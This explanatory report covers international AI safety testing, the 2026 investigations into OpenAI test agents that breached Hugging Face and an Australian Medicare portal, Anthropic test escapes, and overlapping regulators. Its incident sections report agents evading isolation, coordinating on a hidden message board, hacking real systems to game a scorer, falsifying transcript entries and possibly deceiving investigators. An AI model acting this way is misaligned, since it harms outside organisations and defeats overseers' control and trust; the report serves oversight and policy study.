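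### What three institutes learned from one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, ran its first joint exercise on an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it between October and November 2024. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose well-known public tests that were already too easy for leading models. Their technical staff met every week and recorded how each team set up its tests.

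The results come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The reading score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it included.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

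On the mathematics test, Singapore's first result was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. To find the cause, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's final answer and how much text they allowed it to write.

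Such small choices can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, a program that accepts only "36" might reject "36 dollars", and a strict length limit might cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the teams corrected the problem, the results from Singapore and the United States were 0.2 points apart.

The gap on the reading test was even larger, though no team had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent more time improving the instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. The American approach suits testing how well a model can perform, but basic instructions may be closer to how an ordinary customer uses it. The institutes therefore have to agree on the purpose of a test before they can agree on a score. The Network suggested that teams register their methods in advance and report a range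 of results for different set-ups.

Only US AISI ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model scored highest in English and much lower in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered the other scores. Members of the Network thought that native speakers could help make such tests more balanced, which is a good reason to include countries without a frontier developer.

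These were simple tests of an open model. In a test of an unreleased model, two institutes' scores could differ just as easily because of their software, but the logs needed to check this would also contain the developer's confidential information.

The Network has continued to work on methods. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise testing agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions. The tests covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue setting out best practice for evaluations. UK AISI's post on the meeting also covered open questions in the field.

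Britain's bilateral agreements have a similar emphasis. In May 2026 UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on best practice and share research findings. In June the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. Neither was announced as a way for the other country to test models to which developers restrict access.

### Who got the restricted models of 2026

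In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. UK AISI tested it and published an assessment the following week. The rest of Europe had much less information about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic. BSI had not been able to test the model directly.

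The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and in late May the company proposed a way to provide it. But in June the U.S. government ordered Anthropic not to supply certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence, and ENISA learned that its invitation was no longer valid, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some companies kept their access, including Cisco and the industrial security specialist Dragos. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release the newer Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

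By 10 September ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5, but it was not going to get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), so Britain had lost some of its advantage. In November, verified American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 to find and fix flaws in their systems, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Using a model for defence is different from evaluating it, but agencies that use it every day will learn things that a government without access can't.

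Britain tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it is unclear which other governments, if any, had early access. UK AISI reported in September that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than OpenAI's previous models.

When Mythos Preview appeared, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. By June a European agency needed the American government's permission as well as the company's. If the report about Mythos 5.1 is correct, Britain faced the same problem despite having a capable testing institute. Access depended on the developer's choices and American export policy, both of which could change between model versions.

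### What institutes should tell each other

A government without access to the model could still benefit from another government's results. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed how the British and American institutes could decide what to pass on to the wider Network. For any information that would be useful to share, they would ask whether it could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks if it leaked, and whether it includes a company's proprietary information.

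If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually. Applied to typical material, the test produces three groups:

- **Share by default:** standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons about running an institute.
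- **Decide case by case:** early research, risk forecasts, detailed testing methods, and results on models that are already public.
- **Keep from the Network for now:** results on models before release, access to those models, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

Sharing would help smaller institutes avoid repeating basic work. It could also bring countries closer to common expectations, so that companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. The main objection is that institutes without legal powers depend on developers' goodwill, and a company might refuse to share any more if it found that a dozen governments had its secrets. Wider sharing also raises the risk of leaks, as it does among private evaluators.

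The proposal is sensible, but its categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. In the Llama pilot, the three institutes could explain their different scores only by sharing code and output logs. Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the middle group, so the Network could receive two conflicting results without the material needed to reconcile them. The institutes could reduce this risk by agreeing on test software and settings beforehand, since those are mostly in the group they should share by default.

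Sharing with the European Union raises another concern, because its AI Office is also a regulator. A developer may be less willing to confide in UK AISI if its information could reach a body that investigates violations of the AI Act. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommended that the two institutions work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or special access. They saw more room for joint tests after release, clear policies on who evaluates which system, and mutual recognition of results.

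### Testing once and sharing the result

If governments recognised each other's results, a developer could have its model tested once instead of negotiating with every country. Scale AI, an American company, announced a version of this in February 2025. Scale would develop tests with US AISI, and developers could then have Scale run them and choose whether to share the results with the international network of institutes. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own expensive testing facilities and make testing easier for smaller developers.

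The saving would help governments, especially those with only a few technical staff. But under Scale's plan the developer would choose whether to share the results, so it could share only the reassuring ones. It would be better if the developer agreed before the test begins on which governments will get the result.

Governments would have trouble relying on a single test. If Singapore alone had tested Llama and shared its first mathematics score, every other country would have received the wrong score. The AI Security Institute has written that the science of evaluation is too young for a test to certify a model as safe. One country can reasonably accept another's measurement of what a model did on certain tasks, but it still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable at home.

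National security makes a single test harder to arrange. Government testers may not want to build what they know about threats into a test that other countries or a company will run. A government may also be reluctant to tell others that a model from one of its own companies has a powerful new ability. Developers have commercial reasons to keep results secret before release, when other governments would find them most useful.

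Security is another argument for having fewer test sites. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack and announced changes to make its testing environment more secure. If an institute with years of experience can lose control of a test, it is risky for many less experienced institutes to run the same dangerous model. Those institutes could instead send staff to work alongside the one that already has the model, so they could check the methods and see the results without setting up another copy.

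## Several inquiries into one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research each investigated the intrusion. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its systems but not who it was. OpenAI held the agents' own records, and the joint team saw what OpenAI gave it.

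### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had the first warnings. By its own account, around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. When it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

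Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The company caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but they didn't know which model. They had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

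OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Neither company could have matched its evidence to the other's alone. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account.

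OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a technical post-mortem, and that evening the joint team started work at OpenAI. OpenAI and the joint team published their reports simultaneously on 26 August.

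Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to act. This finding came from OpenAI's own report, in which the company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The joint team could not have established this, because its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the company had responded.

### How the outside inquiry worked

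In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed.

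METR had recently proposed a much wider inquiry for incidents like this. According to The Decoder, it would also cover root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The three investigators had six days on site, over three visits, and left those questions out.

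OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence. The team could ask for data but couldn't search the company's systems. It also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away. OpenAI did make nine researchers available for in-depth conversations.

At first the team had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI soon added about 200 more. To check how complete the set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 about the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

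On the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search, including some the team already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had found the agents behind six more. The check was probably their most valuable step, because it exposed a gap that someone reading only the first set would not have noticed. They could fill the gap only because OpenAI invited them back. Earlier in August, they had told the company they were willing to publish with the smaller set if they could describe its limits.

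Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The investigators worried that the model might be too charitable to the agents under study in this way, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also judged that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without the model.

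### What it found

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given test tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. The team found a few that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

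These findings have stated limits. The data was missing a small share of the agents' messages and actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the team found were small tests and easy to spot, but the team might have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, whereas the team's private report had included more than 100. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They paraphrased some of the reasoning they couldn't quote.

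### Comparing the two reports

OpenAI's report covers a longer period and more of the company's own conduct, while the joint team's report has more on what the agents were trying to do.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Two, mainly an internal research model | The same two, about 95% and 5% of the agents | OpenAI |
| What did agents do inside Hugging Face? | A detailed account | An outline; the extent of the breach was out of scope | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
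| Why did they attack? | To solve their test tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | OpenAI |
| What warnings came earlier? | Several, from May onwards | Mostly out of scope | OpenAI |
| Would new safeguards have helped? | Current monitoring would have raised the alarm over a day before the breach | Out of scope | OpenAI |

The reports agree that agents found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, got into its systems on 11 July and made their last meaningful attack on 13 July. They differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI wrote that agents had inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, while the joint team thought that stealing answers mattered less to them than understanding the scorer. Both could be true of different agents, but the remedies differ, because keeping answers off the internet would not deter an agent that is mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

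Hugging Face's evidence can't settle what the agent intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, which is a reasonable reading of a log of actions. Only OpenAI's transcripts contain the agents' reasoning, including cases where they knew they were exceeding their task and carried on. Hugging Face later softened its wording about answer keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

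### Two reports from one body of evidence

The best-supported finding is that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, since two companies found the same credentials, server name and outside account in separate records. Findings about the number of agents and their motives rest on records that only OpenAI held. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that stored it. The joint team thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but if they had, both reports would contain the same error.

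Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a set of records lacks an important event, and a 10% chance that an investigator overlooks the event when it is there. One inquiry misses it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Two inquiries with separate records and separate staff both miss it only 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). If they share the records, both miss it whenever the records lack it, and also when both overlook it:

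0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.109

The chance that both miss it is now 10.9%, about three times as high. Adding more investigators can't bring the chance below 10%, because none of them can find what isn't in the records.

A second team can still catch misinterpretations when it reads the same evidence, and this one also tested whether the evidence was complete. But the two reports' interpretations were not fully independent. OpenAI drew on the joint team's work for its own report and commented on several of the team's drafts. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't charged with confirming its claims. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers and validate key findings; CrowdStrike brought expertise, but it was working for the company under investigation.

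A stronger test would compare Hugging Face's log with OpenAI's transcripts, event by event. An action in the log but in none of the transcripts would reveal a gap that could not be found from OpenAI's records alone. The joint team consulted Hugging Face's published account, but both of its main datasets came from OpenAI.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps evaluate Anthropic's models. Irregular opened its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

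Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and wanted METR to review them, but at the end of August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described that review as planned. The company announced a signed agreement with METR on 9 September, 41 days after its first disclosure. OpenAI had reached its agreement with METR in eight days, but for a much narrower inquiry.

Under the agreement, METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic allows employees to share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for similar behaviour elsewhere, which OpenAI's scope excluded. Some of METR's other work for Anthropic has had much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a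 single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

The wider access to transcripts looks sensible because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company disclosed this fourth incident, which dated from January but went unnoticed until August, on the day it announced the agreement. Finding all four took a scan of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An outside team limited to the original 141,006 runs could have confirmed Anthropic's first account and still missed the fourth incident.

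If the eight weeks ran from the announcement, they ended on 4 November. The next day, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that this report was separate from the incident inquiry. It is unclear from press coverage whether the two sides have extended that inquiry.

### What to settle before the next incident

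In both cases, the company and its investigators had to negotiate terms after the damage was done. A standing arrangement could settle several of these terms in advance, starting with how to preserve records. A company under attack needs to shut down and rebuild its systems quickly, which can destroy evidence. At OpenAI, many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' environments had been reset, and individual actions had no recorded times. Companies could agree to copy the relevant records before rebuilding, let an outsider verify the copy, and keep the model in a secure setting where investigators can test it. They would also need to keep test records for a long time, since Anthropic's January incident might never have been found if the records had been deleted after six months.

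The victim needs access too. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. The joint team had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until the company switched them off. Developers could approve trusted incident responders beforehand so that safeguards don't delay the investigation. They could also promise a victim the records of what their agents did on its systems in exchange for the victim's logs, with customers' data removed from both.

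Interviews are harder to arrange fairly. The joint team spoke to OpenAI researchers who were already investigating the incident and had formed impressions of it. The most useful witnesses to the missed warnings would be the staff who handled the alerts in June and early July. An outside team should ideally interview them separately, before they read the company's draft findings, but the company's lawyers may want to speak to them first, especially if official proceedings are likely. Witnesses also need some protection. KJZZ reported that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had helped investigate the attack. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make others wary of talking.

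Somebody also has to tell the other organisations affected. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed until the company contacted them, and that in late July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic has since said that it notified everyone affected. The OpenAI agents had also used accounts on other services and a customer's system hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the company's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

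The developer is usually best placed to give notice, because it can trace where its agents went. But when a test runs in a partner's environment, the partner may hold some of the records. The two should therefore agree beforehand on who will give notice and how soon. OpenAI plans to clarify who inside the company decides on such notices. It would also help if an outsider checked that the list of affected organisations is complete. The joint team could not do this at OpenAI because its scope excluded targets unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

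## Regulators with overlapping powers over one company

Evaluators can see OpenAI's records only if the company agrees, but public authorities can often order it to hand them over. By November 2026, five authorities on three continents had questioned OpenAI about AI agents that had escaped its control.

### Five authorities and one set of records

| Authority | Legal basis | What it has sought | Possible sanction |
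|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | Information on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal law against unfair or deceptive practices | Records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy; executives' testimony | A lawsuit and binding orders, with fines mainly for breaking those orders |
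| Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management | Congress's power to investigate | Answers to 16 questions, with documents | None directly, though Congress can issue subpoenas and pursue contempt |
| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Details of every known incident | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
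| Australian parliamentary committee on AI | Parliament's power of inquiry | Testimony about breaches of government websites | None directly; it can recommend new laws |

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and used them within the month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers it receives are inadequate, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations.

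The AI Act may not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during a test, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree, and no court has ruled. The dispute doesn't affect California's case, because consumer protection and nuisance law make no exception for unreleased models.

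The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating AI companies since the summer. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands of more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency had not announced any violation when Keith (2026) described the investigation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

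The Senate inquiry began on 9 September with a letter from Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman. He drew heavily on the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack. He also wrote that there was evidence OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* pointed out that this question was outside the investigators' scope. Hawley acknowledged the report's limits and gave them as a reason for his own inquiry.

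Other members of Congress made separate requests. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get information about OpenAI's models immediately, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). House members asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported.

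California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information before he sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

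The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records that Bonta says the subpoenas did not produce, because each side must give the other relevant evidence during discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case might lead to a fuller account of events and an order to improve safeguards. If the two sides settle early, the public may never see the fuller account.

The financial penalties could be trivial. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than that in a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests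 its models is a greater threat to the company than the penalties.

Alabama issued its own subpoena in August under its deceptive trade practices law, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

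Most of these authorities want the same incident records for different purposes. The FTC and California need to know whether OpenAI deceived anyone, the Commission needs to know whether it managed its risks, and the legislators need to know whether the law should change. OpenAI could therefore give each of them a truthful but different selection of records. An authority would notice what was missing only if it compared what it received with what another authority received.

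### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how late a government can learn that an AI agent has been in its systems. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

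| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

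The government therefore got its first notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more first. He conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, and agreed that the agency might not have found the breach on its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

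Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government also needed one address for urgent reports and somebody responsible for passing them on, because a legal deadline would not have fixed this part of the delay.

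The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman declined to appear before the committee. A parliament can do little to compel a witness who is abroad, but a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. California's complaint in San Francisco also cites the June breaches, which embarrassed the Australian government.

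### Reporting deadlines

Several laws give developers deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the laws define an incident differently and count the deadline from different moments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act.

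| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred | When it learns that its model was involved |
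| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The AI Act's fines, if the company has broken the Act |

If all three reporting periods for the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU (for a cybersecurity breach) and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after the California deadline.

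OpenAI may not have owed anyone a report. New York's law wasn't in force, and the breach happened outside the EU. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside both definitions.

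These reports also go to regulators rather than victims. Under SB 53, the developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, so even a prompt report about the Medicare portal might not have reached Services Australia. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI says it would welcome. To help future victims, the scheme would have to require developers to notify the organisation whose systems an agent entered, as well as the government.

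### Can one audit count several times?

A developer can reuse much of the evidence from one audit, such as test results, training records and interviews, with other authorities. The audit's conclusion is harder to reuse, because auditors must answer a different question under each set of rules.

The EU Code calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model's systemic risks. A company is excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far they used outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. An evaluator could satisfy the Code by testing a model thoroughly without checking whether the company had followed its framework.

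California's two newer laws deal mainly with who does the checking. SB 813, which the governor approved in September, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither obliges OpenAI to commission a particular audit, but they could make one report easier to reuse if other authorities trusted California's process for screening auditors. Before relying on the same report in Illinois, a developer would have to compare the definitions and deadlines in that state's separate measure, SB 315, with those in the other laws.

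The White House Accord of 29 September is the loosest of these commitments. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described it as a voluntary statement of principles on "robust internal controls". Almost any serious audit would probably satisfy its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could not use that promise to meet the Code's requirements, because the Accord doesn't bind the Commission.

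The findings on subversion from Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, for example, could support the Accord's promise and give the EU some evidence on loss of control. But the assessment will not cover biological or cyber capabilities, or whether OpenAI has followed its SB 53 framework.

ChatGPT may also come under a second set of EU audit rules. In October 2025 the Commission was considering whether to designate it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*). OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users of its search feature in the EU, and the threshold for designation is 45 million. Designation would require audits of the risks the service poses to society. Joan Barata, a law professor, told Jahangir that these duties would clearly overlap with those in the AI Act.

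To serve several authorities, a single audit would have to cover as much as the broadest rule requires, and its auditor would have to meet the strictest test of independence. The audit would also need a separate conclusion for each legal question, and each authority would have to agree to accept it. SB 53 allows a limited form of this acceptance by letting the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal regime.

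Accepting a report made for another regime is different from exempting a company because it has dealt with another authority. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had sought such an exemption by asking California to drop the bill's requirements for developers that work with the federal government on evaluation. OpenAI's Kwon replied that the company had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The exemption Calvin described would be bad for California, because a federal test of a model's abilities doesn't check whether the company reports its incidents.

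### How bank supervisors share a company

Large banks have had the same problem for decades. A bank may have its headquarters in one country and subsidiaries in 30 others, each with its own supervisor. Supervisors deal with this by forming a college, a standing group for one bank. In the EU it works roughly like this:

1. The supervisor of the parent bank, known as the home supervisor, invites the supervisors of its important foreign operations.
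2. The members agree in writing on what they may share and how they will keep it confidential.
3. Each assesses the part of the bank it supervises, and the home supervisor combines the results into a view of the whole group.
4. They plan inspections together so that they don't repeat one another's work.
5. They try to reach a joint decision on how much capital the bank needs, usually within four months. If they can't agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and the others decide for their local subsidiaries.

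Colleges of regulators have failed when a bank was badly organised or close to collapse. Regulators set one up in the late 1980s for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was registered in Luxembourg but largely run from London. No single supervisor was responsible for the whole bank, and until 1987 two accounting firms audited different parts of it. By the time regulators closed it in July 1991, it had hidden a huge fraud for years. A developer that gives each evaluator one part of the company to examine could hide problems in a similar way.

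Cooperation between authorities can break down in an emergency, as it did over Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank. In late September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue it together. Within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch business on its own. The authorities had cooperated for years, but each government had to answer to its own taxpayers once large losses were at stake.

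A college for OpenAI would first need a chair. An American federal regulator would be the natural choice, but none has general responsibility for frontier AI. The FTC enforces consumer law, while CAISI tests models by agreement and can't compel anything. Members would also need legal permission to share confidential information across borders.

California would find it hard to join confidential discussions about OpenAI while suing the company. It could send officials who are barred from passing anything to the litigation team, but OpenAI would probably still object, with some reason. A college would be most useful in emergencies. If its members had agreed beforehand that a report to one would reach all of them within a day, the Australian government would not have had to depend on a public inbox.

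### One regulator in the lead

EU data protection law gives one national authority the main responsibility for a company that operates across the Union. The General Data Protection Regulation sets out the procedure:

1. The authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment becomes the lead authority.
2. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
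3. They have four weeks to object, with reasons.
4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the authorities, settles the dispute by a vote that binds them.
5. The lead authority then issues the final decision.

This spares a company from a separate investigation in every member state. It also creates a bottleneck, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Critics have long accused the Irish authority of being slow and lenient. It had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the Board required it to reconsider, and in 2021 it imposed a fine of €225 million. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of data to the United States, after the Board overruled its plan not to impose a fine.

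Companies can also change their lead authority. OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Dublin while Italy's data protection authority was investigating ChatGPT. When the Italian authority finished its inquiry in December 2024, it sent the file to Ireland. OpenAI may have chosen Dublin for unrelated reasons, but the rule lets a company under scrutiny choose its future regulator by deciding where to put its European headquarters.

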